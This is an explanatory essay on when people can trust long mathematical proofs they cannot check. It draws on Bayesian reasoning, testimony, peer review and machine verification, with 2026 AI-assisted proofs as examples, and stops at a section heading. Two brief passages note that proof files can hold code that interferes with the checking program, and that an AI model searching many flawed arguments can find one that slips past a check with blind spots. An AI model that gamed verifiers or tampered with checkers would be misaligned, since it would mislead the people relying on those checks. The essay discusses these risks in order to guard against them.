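# Trusting long proofs without understanding them: expert testimony, spot checks and machine checking

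## What it means to accept a proof one cannot check

A mathematical proof is an argument that goes from stated premises to a conclusion in steps, each of which follows from what came before. A person with the right training can usually check a proof by reading it, but some proofs are too long for that, and others are too hard for the person who needs the result. The question of what such a person may justifiably believe belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the reasons for belief, though much of the work on it comes from probability theory and computer science.

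In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line, in 17 million lines of computer code. A number theorist whose best result assumes the hypothesis has to decide whether to drop the assumption from her paper and call her result a theorem. Reading the code at a minute a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take her about 140 years. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge did not offer a printed version, which he said would be far too long for any human to check. One team has since cut the code to some 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Reading that version at the same pace would take about 160 working days, and few people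 who rely on the hypothesis will spend that long on it.

### Formal and informal proofs

Mathematicians publish informal proofs, which are written in prose and symbols and leave routine steps to the reader. A formal proof is written in a fixed symbolic language, and every step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, so a program can check each step.

Even for a very small theorem, a formal proof is much longer than an ordinary one, though none of its steps is difficult. The sum of two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). For most readers that is the whole proof. A formal version has to begin with the definition (n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k), name the two whole numbers the definition supplies, substitute them into the sum, cite the distributive law to rewrite it, and then apply a rule of logic to conclude from this particular a + b that a suitable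 whole number exists.

*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) describes published proofs as informal approximations to formal ones, with many steps only hinted at and others omitted. One of its examples, from the philosopher Don Fallis, is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says roughly that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's argument depended on the claim that the proof of his first incompleteness theorem could be carried out within a formal system. He had given that proof only informally, and decades passed before anyone published a full proof of the second theorem.

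Published proofs also contain small mistakes fairly often, according to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Most of these mistakes do no lasting harm. An error is repairable if a competent reader can correct it with known methods, and fatal if the conclusion remains unproved without substantial new work. When mathematicians call an informal proof correct, they usually mean that it has no fatal errors.

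### Truth, validity and understanding

A proof is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, but this guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. For example, the premises that every odd number above 1 is prime and that 9 is an odd number above 1 validly imply that 9 is prime, which is false. The number theorist's paper had a milder form of this weakness because it assumed the Riemann hypothesis. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that a great deal of published mathematics rests on the same assumption. These papers prove only that their results hold if the hypothesis is true.

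A worthless argument can also reach a true conclusion. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. So an error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, and good reasons to believe a theorem do not make any particular proof of it valid. Most mathematicians were already quite convinced of the Riemann hypothesis when Easwaran wrote in 2009, although they had no proof. They relied on the absence of counterexamples and on how much the conjecture explained and unified.

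Whether the reader understands why the conclusion holds is a further question. Alpöge worked with Claude, an AI model made by his employer Anthropic, and conceded in a footnote that he had yet to master Claude's share of the argument. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) says that convincing people of a theorem and explaining it to them used to be one act, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Once software does the checking, a person can have excellent grounds for thinking a proof valid without understanding how it works.

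The number theorist strictly needs only the truth of the hypothesis. The validity of Alpöge's proof matters to her because a valid proof shows that the hypothesis is true, and she doesn't need to understand the proof unless she wants to adapt its methods. With a formal proof, she also has to worry about whether the code proves the statement she has in mind or a similar one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the statement and the proof separately for this reason. These communities maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its main library of mathematics.

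### Grounds for belief

The traditional reason to accept a proof is that one has followed every step oneself, but no one can do this for most of the mathematics they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. They are then relying on testimony, which is someone's statement that a claim is true or a proof correct, taken by the hearer as a reason to believe it. People learn much of what they know about history, science and politics this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes.

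A reader can instead make a spot check, checking only some of the steps, chosen at random or by judgement. Easwaran, following Fallis, thinks most mathematicians usually read papers this way. Computer scientists have found that an author can encode a proof so that reading a few randomly chosen bits of it exposes any false claim with a known probability. A program can also check every step of a formal proof, and the reader then has to trust the program, the computer it runs on and the accuracy of the formal statement.

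In practice people combine expert testimony, spot checks and machine checking. A number theorist who reads that several programs accepted the Riemann proof, but runs none of them herself, is relying on testimony about a machine check. Her belief can be no firmer than her trust in the people who say they ran the programs.

### Being uncertain of a logical truth

None of these grounds gives complete certainty, so comparing them requires degrees of belief. Mathematicians already talk this way. The Hindustan Times quotes James Maynard of the University of Oxford as 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. The standard theory of rational belief appears to rule out such a statement, even though it sounds sensible.

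That theory, Bayesian epistemology, represents a person's confidence in a claim as a number between 0 and 1, called her credence. It requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. Credences are never negative, the credences in all the distinct possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so its credence must be 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out. Similarly, if A entails B, a person's credence in B must be at least as high as her credence in A. Someone who is sure of the axioms of arithmetic must then be sure of every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

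The usual defence of the probability axioms is based on betting. Suppose that T is a logical truth and that someone has credence 0.9 in it and 0.1 in its negation. Her credences make $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if T is false. But T cannot be false, so if she buys the ticket she is certain to lose her $10. Bayesians call a set of credences incoherent if it commits its owner to a sure loss in this way.

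Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, called it absurd to require rational agents to be logically omniscient. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress. Easwaran adds that a rational agent of the kind the probability axioms describe could not do mathematics, since she would already know all the theorems. Some Bayesians answer that omniscience is an ideal, which people can fall short of without blame. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that this defence fails on any reading of "ideally rational". Either way, the advice to be certain of all and only the theorems is useless to someone trying to find out whether a particular statement is a theorem.

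Garber's own remedy was to apply probability only to the sentences that matter for the problem in hand, and to treat "A entails B" as one of them: a single unanalysed sentence, with its logical structure hidden from the calculation. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of assigning true or false to these basic sentences. "A entails B" comes out true in some states and false in others, and a credence of 0.9 in it no longer leads to a sure loss. To make the sentence behave like a claim about entailment, Garber added one condition:

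P(B | A and "A entails B") = 1

The condition requires anyone who learns that A is true and that A entails B to become certain of B. He showed that a person can satisfy it and still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "A entails B", except in the trivial case where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. The condition also connects validity with truth as one would want. If the number theorist is certain of the axioms and has credence 0.9 that they entail T, her credence in T must be at least 0.9.

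The remedy is only partial, because Garber's agent must still recognise every tautology built from the basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Easwaran objects that people can reasonably be unsure whether a very long formula is a tautology. He also discusses Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal to give credences only to a limited set of sentences, perhaps those short enough for the person to grasp, and to demand omniscience only about inferences that stay inside that set. But a proof can have an enormous number of lines that are each easy to grasp, as long formal proofs very often do. Gaifman's rules would still require certainty about the conclusion of such a proof, and Easwaran finds it plausible that a rational mathematician could doubt it.

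So there is no settled theory of rational uncertainty in mathematics, but Garber's device is enough for weighing evidence about one proof. It lets a person assign a probability to the claim "this proof is valid" and revise that probability as evidence comes in.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for revising it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the rule as

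posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A factor above 1 supports the hypothesis, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

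The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which Easwaran discusses at length, is a convenient example because arithmetic alone determines whether a number is prime, so all the uncertainty is in the person. Each round uses a new random number. A prime passes every round, while a number that is not prime passes a given round with probability at most 1/4. Each pass therefore has a Bayes factor of at least 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4 in favor of the number being prime.

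About one in 230 whole numbers near 10^100 is prime, so the prior odds that one picked at random is prime are 1 to 229. After one pass the odds are at least 4 to 229, and the number is still probably not prime. Ten passes multiply the prior odds by at least 4^10, or 1,048,576, which makes them roughly 4,600 to 1 in favour. After twenty passes they are nearly five billion to 1.

Multiplying the factors like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, which Orloff and Bloom call conditional independence. The rounds of the primality test meet this condition because each uses a new random number. If two referees learned the same mistaken lemma from the same textbook, their judgments are not conditionally independent, and multiplying their separate factors overstates the evidence their agreement provides.

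### Honest and misleading authors

The value of a successful check also depends on the author's honesty. An honest author sometimes makes mistakes but has no reason to make them where the reader is least likely to look, whereas an author who wants to mislead can deliberately put an error there.

Suppose a reader always checks the first fifty pages of a manuscript and skims the rest. If the author is honest, finding no error in those pages is some evidence that the proof is correct, because an author who makes fatal errors has some chance of making one early. But if the author knows the reader's habit and puts a false step on page 80, the flawed proof will pass as surely as a sound one would. Passing then has a Bayes factor of 1, which means it gives the reader no evidence that the proof is correct. If she instead picks pages at random once the manuscript is final, the author can't place the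 error where he knows she won't check, although she may still miss a single false step.

A reader's distrust of an author matters only for the parts of a proof that the reader has not checked. Easwaran says he can learn a good deal from someone he does not trust at all, if that person presents a deductive argument and he can see for himself that the premises are credible and each step follows.

A complete machine check comes close to this, but it needs its own precautions, because a file of code can contain instructions that interfere with the program checking it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that examined the Riemann proof therefore ran their checkers on an inert export, a bare record of the proof that kept the checks apart from any malicious code in the original files. This meant they did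 not have to judge Alpöge's motives.

A proof can also mislead without anyone intending it to. An AI model may produce thousands of flawed arguments before one passes a check. If the check misses some kind of error, a long enough search is likely to turn up a flawed argument that passes. A reader who sees only that argument is then in much the same position as one whose author knew which pages she would skip.

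## Whether length alone makes a proof doubtful

A longer proof gives its author and its readers more chances to make a mistake. Philosophers have asked since the seventeenth century whether confidence in a theorem should therefore fall as its proof grows. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Anyone who carries out or checks a step has some chance of getting it wrong, however simple the step is.
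2. A single wrong step leaves the conclusion unproved.
3. Errors at different steps are independent of one another.
4. The reader has no reason to believe the conclusion apart from the steps.

If all four hold, the chance that the proof is valid shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, and the reader has less and less reason to believe the conclusion.

### Descartes and Hume on long demonstrations

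René Descartes thought long deductions were weak because they rely on memory. He made this argument in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise he probably wrote in the 1620s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020). The treatise contrasts intuition, which grasps something so simple that no doubt remains, with deduction, which passes through a series of intuitions. Someone who has worked out how A compares with B, B with C, C with D and D with E does not yet see how A compares with E. She must also remember the earlier comparisons, so the conclusion is only as certain as her memory of them. Descartes warned that the least oversight breaks the chain and destroys the certainty of the conclusion.

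Descartes's remedy was to run through the chain of inferences repeatedly, until the reasoner could pass from the first link to the last so fast that she barely needed her memory. This is feasible with five magnitudes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a long enough chain she would lose track of some inferences no matter how often she went through it.

David Hume thought that even short proofs were not certain. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he granted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but argued that people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should therefore consider how often her reasoning has failed before and adjust her confidence to match. Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof when he first finds it. His confidence grows each time he goes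 over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Hume took this gradual growth to show that the mathematician never had more than a high probability of being right.

Hume argued that even the simplest sums are only probable. Nobody, he said, claims more than probability for the total of a very long column of figures, and if one gradually shortens the column to two numbers, there is no point at which probability becomes certainty. He added that if each single addition were certain, the total of the long column would be certain too.

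### The arithmetic of accumulated error

Suppose that a proof has n steps and that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A given step is right with probability 1 − e, so

probability that every step is right = (1 − e)^n

If a proof has 10,000 steps and the error rate is one in 10,000, the chance that every step is right is about 37%. For a reader to be 99% confident that every step is right, the error rate must be about one in a million. The table gives other cases, including a proof of 76,000 steps, roughly the number of lines in the shortened Riemann proof.

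| Steps | One error in 1,000 | One error in 10,000 | One error in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 99% |
| 76,000 | practically 0 | 0.05% | 93% |

If each of the original 17 million lines counts as a step, 99% confidence would require an error rate of about one in 1.7 billion steps, and no human reader is that accurate.

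When e is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product ne, the average number of errors in a proof of that length. Rechecking lowers this number. If a proof contains one error on average and a check catches nine errors in ten, the chance that none remains rises from 37% to about 90%. A second check of the same quality raises it to 99%, if the second reader isn't prone to miss the same errors as the first. These figures illustrate Hume's remark that confidence grows with each review.

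The number of steps, n, and the chance of error in each, e, also depend on how finely the author divides the argument. A proof in 100 large steps, each with a 1% chance of error, has about a 37% chance of being entirely right. If the author expands it into 10,000 small steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, that rises to about 99%, even though the proof is longer.

A published proof may have far fewer steps than its formal counterpart, so it isn't obvious which steps to count. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) asks how mathematicians can reliably meet a standard of correctness based on formal proofs, which are fragile and complex, and describes practices that help them do so. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) values these observations but argues that turning an informal proof into a formal one is a creative act rather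 than a routine procedure. If so, someone who reads the informal proof is not checking thousands of formal steps, and the number of those steps is a poor guide to how likely she is to make a mistake.

### Hume's regress of doubts

Hume argued that a person should also doubt her estimate of her own reliability. Suppose she finishes a calculation and, recalling her past mistakes, puts the chance that it is right at 90%. She may have misjudged her record, so she should correct the 90% to allow for that, and then allow for error in the correction, and so on. He argued that each new doubt removes some of her remaining confidence, and that an endless series of doubts must finally reduce it to nothing.

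The mathematics does not support this, because confidence can be reduced endlessly and still stay high. Someone who starts with a confidence of 1 and loses a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on forever, never falls below 8/9. Corrections can also go upwards. Schechter points out in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* that people needn't think they are more likely to be overconfident than underconfident. If the woman with the calculation thinks her true success rate is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, the average is still 90%, and her confidence should stay there.

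Hume said that nobody had ever sincerely believed the sceptical conclusion. He thought belief survives because, after the first correction or two, the reasoning becomes strained and loses its influence on the imagination. He took this to show that belief has more to do with feeling than with thought. This psychological answer may explain why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The argument from accumulated error doesn't depend on the regress, because it needs only the first correction, which allows for a person's record of mistakes.

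### Whether competent deduction preserves justification

Schechter argues mainly against closure, the principle that if a person is justified in believing some premises and competently deduces a conclusion from them, she is justified in believing the conclusion. Arguments with many premises are already a problem for this principle. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone may justifiably believe of each ticket that it will lose, but she can't justifiably conclude that they all will, because the small risks of error in the premises add up. This can't happen with only one premise, since a conclusion is at least as probable as any premise that entails it. Many philosophers have therefore kept closure for deductions from a single premise.

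Schechter argues that closure fails even for inferences from a single premise. He imagines a person who starts from one justified premise and makes an extremely long series of simple inferences, each from the result of the one before. She makes no mistakes, but she knows that she sometimes does, and she has no other evidence about the conclusion. She should think it likely that she has made a mistake somewhere, so it would be irresponsible of her to believe the conclusion. If every inference preserved her justification, she would be justified in believing it, so at least one inference must not. Schechter explains that her rational confidence drops very slightly with each step.

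Wedgwood (2012) defends a version of closure on which a person who competently infers a conclusion from justified beliefs is always in a position to justifiably believe it. Schechter adapts one way to defend closure against the problem of long chains of inference from Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge. On this defense, the reasoner is justified in believing her conclusion, but her doubts about herself prevent her from being justified in believing that she is justified.

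Schechter replies with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn her plane, then learns that at her altitude she probably has hypoxia, which impairs reasoning and can go unnoticed. In fact she is well and her calculation is correct. Turning the plane without checking the calculation would still be irresponsible, which is hard to explain if she was fully justified in believing the result.

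Another objection is that nobody can coherently use a rule of inference while believing she ought not to use it, so doubting one's own most basic rules is impossible or irrational. Schechter answers that someone who has made a long chain of inferences can trust her rules completely and still worry that she may have misapplied one of them through inattention or fatigue.

Part of the disagreement is about what "justified" means. If it requires only that each inference be valid and skilfully made, a flawless chain of inferences can justify its conclusion, however long it is. But a person can't tell from her own perspective whether her chain was flawless, and if she has to act on the conclusion, she needs to know how far to rely on it. Schechter's sense of the word, which he ties to responsible belief, is more useful to her. How much confidence she should give up is a separate question, and the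 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* notes that there are no obvious general rules for settling a conflict between direct evidence and doubts about one's own judgment.

### Whether errors are independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if mistakes at different steps are independent. Mistakes often come in groups, because a reader who misunderstands a definition will probably misjudge many steps that use it. Suppose 10,000 steps fall into 500 groups of 20, and a reader gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it wrong. The error rate per step is unchanged, but the chance of getting every step right rises from 37% to about 95%.

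Suppose each of a proof's n steps has probability e of containing an error. If we don't assume the errors are independent, the chance of at least one can be anywhere from e to ne (capped at 1). For 10,000 steps with a one in 10,000 chance of error each, the range is 0.01% to 100%. If the chance per step is one in a million, the total can't exceed 1%, however the errors are related.

Steps can also support one another. Hume noticed that merchants rely less on their accountants' skill than on the structure of the accounts. If a conclusion depends on a single chain of 2k steps, each with probability e of being wrong, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^(2k). If two separate chains of k steps each establish the conclusion, it loses its support only when both fail, which has probability (1 − (1 − e)^k)^2. With k = 1,000 and one error per 10,000 steps, the risk falls from 18% for the single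 chain to 0.9% for the two chains.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, model a whole proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A simulated reader counts each claim as true or false, starting with a mild leaning towards true. The program then goes through the claims many times, usually making each one match the majority of its neighbours. The assumed error rate determines how strongly neighbours influence each other. Support runs from premises to conclusions and also backwards, so a plausible conclusion makes the reader more confident of the claims behind it. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time she counts it as true.

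Viteri and DeDeo (2020) applied the model to 48 proofs written in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and to a few texts whose networks they coded by hand. Below a certain error rate, belief jumped from uncertainty to near-certainty. The first version of their paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, reports results for an error rate of one in 100. For the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, the network had 12,407 claims and the average belief in the theorem was 0.989. At the same error rate, a single chain of 12,407 steps would have a less than one in 10^54 chance of being free of errors. For Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they coded by hand as 142 claims, the average belief was 0.941.

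The jump depends on the number of paths through the network. Influence weakens along each path, but the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to compensate. A simple chain has only one path, so it can't produce the jump. More trust in plausible conclusions doesn't always help. If the backward influence becomes too strong compared with the forward influence, the reader's belief in the theorem comes to depend on what she thought of it beforehand, and her certainty falls.

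These results describe how people become convinced and don't show that the proofs are valid. A step that cites two lemmas normally needs both, so a second lemma adds another way for the step to fail. In the model, however, believing either lemma raises belief in the step, even if the reader rejects the other. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed proof with reasonable-looking consequences could convince mathematicians just as suddenly. They had no comparable collection of invalid proofs, so they couldn't test whether such proofs have a different structure.

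### Broken but fixable proofs

The premise that one wrong step leaves the conclusion unproved is also too strong. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof broken if the argument fails as written and the repair isn't obvious to experts. He calls it fixable if experts could correct all such errors without significant new mathematics. A proof is both broken and fixable if its repairs aren't obvious but require no significant new mathematics.

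One of his examples is Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. For some time mathematicians thought the proof was hopeless, and the first proof they widely accepted was Oswald Veblen's, which used different methods. Later readers judged the flaws in Jordan's proof to be modest, and Thomas Hales published a modernised version that keeps all of its major ideas. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, also contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote detailed notes on it, and Perelman's own methods were enough to correct every problem they found. Mathematicians also accept the classification of finite simple groups despite known errors in its proof.

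D'Alessandro concludes that an acceptable proof need only be correct in outline and fixable where it is broken, a weaker standard than Easwaran's requirement that proofs be transferable. Fixability alone is not enough, because a calculus teacher could repair a badly prepared student's muddled proof of a standard theorem, but nobody would accept the student's version as a proof.

If each of a proof's n steps independently has a probability e of containing an error, and a fraction f of errors are fatal, the chance that the proof contains no fatal error is (1 − fe)^n. For a proof of 10,000 steps, with an error in one step in 10,000 on average and one error in 100 fatal, the chance of no errors is 37%, but the chance of no fatal errors is 99%.

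The value of f is uncertain. D'Alessandro cites Line Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians and concluded that published proofs often contain minor errors but rarely ones that can't be repaired. Seven is a small sample, and the famous cases may be unrepresentative, since experts work hardest to repair the proofs they care about most. D'Alessandro acknowledges that errors in less important papers may never be found.

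Some errors in major proofs have been fatal. Alfred Kempe published a careful argument for the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody disputed it until Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of its cases eleven years later, according to *Mathematical Justification without Proof* (De Toffoli 2025). A correct proof, which still used Kempe's ideas, took roughly a century to find. Other mathematicians had checked Kempe's argument and missed the same flaw, so their checks were much weaker evidence than they would seem if treated as independent. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, also had a serious gap. He needed a year of intense work with Richard Taylor to repair it, according to *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli 2020). Both theorems turned out to be true, and De Toffoli argues that Kempe was justified in believing the four-colour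 theorem while the error in his proof was still unknown.

The argument from accumulated error therefore applies more narrowly. Length alone does not make a proof doubtful. The doubt depends on how likely it is that a fatal error remains, and a long proof in simple, well-checked steps can be safer than a short one with difficult steps. But Schechter's conclusion holds for a person who has gone through a long chain once, has no other evidence for the result, and has no reason to think that her mistakes would be repairable. She can reason correctly throughout and still not be justified in relying on the answer. An accountant who has added up ten thousand figures by hand is in this position, because a single wrong digit makes the total wrong, and the total may not look odd.

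## Relying on experts who say a proof is correct

A number theorist who can't read a proof can ask someone who has read it whether it is correct. The answer is testimony, and philosophers disagree about when testimony justifies belief.

### Whether a hearer needs evidence about the speaker

Reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to consider him reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately come from other people's testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason to doubt what he says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view back to Hume. On this view, believing an expert is an ordinary inference: he says the proof is correct, experts like him are usually right about such things, so the proof is probably correct. Reductionists argue that if positive reasons weren't required, a person could justifiably believe an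 anonymous blogger simply because she knew nothing against him.

Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists ask for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. The local version suits mathematics better, since people's general honesty has little bearing on whether a specialist has judged a proof correctly. But such evidence is hard to get. Someone can check a friend's report of a new puppy by visiting the friend, whereas a number theorist can't easily check a group theorist's record. She learns of his reputation from colleagues, and of their reliability from other colleagues. An outsider can easily test a few mathematical claims, though not most theorems. For example, in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, which anyone can confirm by multiplying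 them.

Non-reductionists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. They compare testimony with perception, which people also trust without first proving it reliable. Critics say this permits gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped and reads in it, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be odd.

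Reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony often agree on mathematical cases. If a stranger sends a number theorist a forty-page proof of a famous conjecture, even a non-reductionist has reason to doubt it, because most such proofs have been wrong. They disagree about a student who uses a theorem from a textbook whose author she knows nothing about. A reductionist thinks she needs some evidence for trusting it, such as the fact that textbook theorems rarely turn out to be false. A non-reductionist thinks she may believe the theorem without such evidence, but she would still need it to decide how much to raise her confidence.

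Philosophers also disagree about what a hearer should do with her own reasons once an authority has spoken. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's testimony replaces them. Her critics, including Lackey, think the hearer should add the testimony to her own reasons as a strong one. Bayes' rule fits the critics' view better, because it multiplies the hearer's prior odds, which reflect her own reasons, by the strength of the new evidence.

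### Knowing what one could not verify

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe, and even know, things she could never verify. Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a theorem, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that he has them. Hardwig concluded that the layperson then has good reasons to believe the theorem too, although she doesn't have the expert's reasons and might not understand them.

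One could object that someone who accepts a proof on experts' word has a sensible belief but no knowledge, since she lacks the evidence. Hardwig answered that this would rule out much of science. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, who came from different specialities and could not have done one another's work. If knowledge requires having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 knew the result. Hardwig thought we could avoid this conclusion by accepting either that a person can know something through others or that the knowledge belongs to the community and to no single member. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that such knowledge depends on the experts' honesty as well as their competence.

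Hardwig's principle does not specify how much confidence passes from one person to the next. Suppose the number theorist hears that a proof is correct from a colleague, who heard it from an editor, who heard it from a referee. If each report independently has a 95% chance of being reliable, the whole chain has an 86% chance. Asking the referee directly would remove two of the three risks.

### Choosing between rival experts

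Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the rivals' arguments, the opinions of other experts, assessments of the rivals' expertise (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the rivals' past records. The dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture shows how much each kind helps.

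The abc conjecture is, roughly, that if two whole numbers a and b have no common factor and are divisible by high powers of primes, their sum c usually isn't. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of about 500 pages that relied on a theory he had invented. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and concluded that one essential step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory.

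A layperson can't judge the arguments directly. Goldman thought a layperson might still learn something from how the rivals debate, such as who answers objections and who avoids them, but here each side said the other had missed the point. Credentials and past records don't settle the matter either. Scholze has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Mochizuki had a strong reputation before 2012. There is some evidence about interests, since the journal that published Mochizuki's papers in 2021 belongs to his institute and he was its chief editor, although he took no part in the decision to publish them.

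According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field considers the abc conjecture still open and Mochizuki's theory faulty. Goldman warned against simply counting how many experts hold each view. If a second expert would agree with the first whether or not the first was right, his agreement has a Bayes factor of 1 and adds no evidence. Many number theorists have never worked through Mochizuki's theory, so some of the majority may only be trusting Scholze and Stix. Mochizuki's supporters aren't clearly more independent, because several of them work closely with him.

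The layperson can still reasonably treat the conjecture as unproved, even if she isn't sure that Scholze and Stix are right. It is enough that two capable readers named a specific faulty step and that, years later, the reply still hasn't convinced most specialists. Spektrum reports that Mochizuki and Stix now refuse to speak to journalists. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising a research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring specialists together, partly around approaches that avoid the disputed theory. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that others have suggested ending the argument with a formal proof. Mochizuki's side would then have to write out the disputed step in a form that a program accepts.

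Experts can also disagree about what a proof has achieved. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Two weeks later, a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee had checked whether the formal version matched the problem. Its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page informal proof. After the committee released the text, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, denied that the result solves half of the prize problem and called the announcement a publicity stunt. Readers should therefore ask which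 claim the five physicists vouched for. They had relied on software to check that the steps were valid and on their own judgement to decide what the result meant, and Woit objects mainly to that judgement.

### What referees check

For most theorems there are no public disputes to follow, and a reader relies on the approval of a journal's referees. In *Checking Correctness in Mathematical Peer Review* (2023), Christian Greiffenhagen used 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports to study what this approval means. The editors thought peer review added some certainty but did not guarantee correctness. Referees sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was a proof, usually because one saw a serious gap where another saw a routine omission. Publication was often only the first step towards acceptance, which came when other mathematicians used the result and it held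 up.

Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove asked in *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010) whether a reader can know that a theorem is true just because it passed peer review. They doubted it, because referees do not always check proofs in detail and journals do not always expect them to.

*The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof* (Andersen, 2021) describes a norm that the mathematical community accepts a proof only after several experts have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) reports that many mathematicians apply the same standard before they use a result in their own work without checking its proof. The paper's explanation is that experts check proofs in different ways, depending on what they know and how they like to work. Each additional expert who finds no error therefore makes it less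 likely that a substantial one remains.

Frequent citation is a poor substitute for such checks. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 physics paper and found an error that undermines its main theorem, Newsbomb reports. The people who cited the paper had not necessarily checked it. Sometimes too few experts are available to ask. In 2020 Scholze asked a group of Lean users to check one of his own proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. The machine check confirmed his argument after half a year.

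### The arithmetic of several referees

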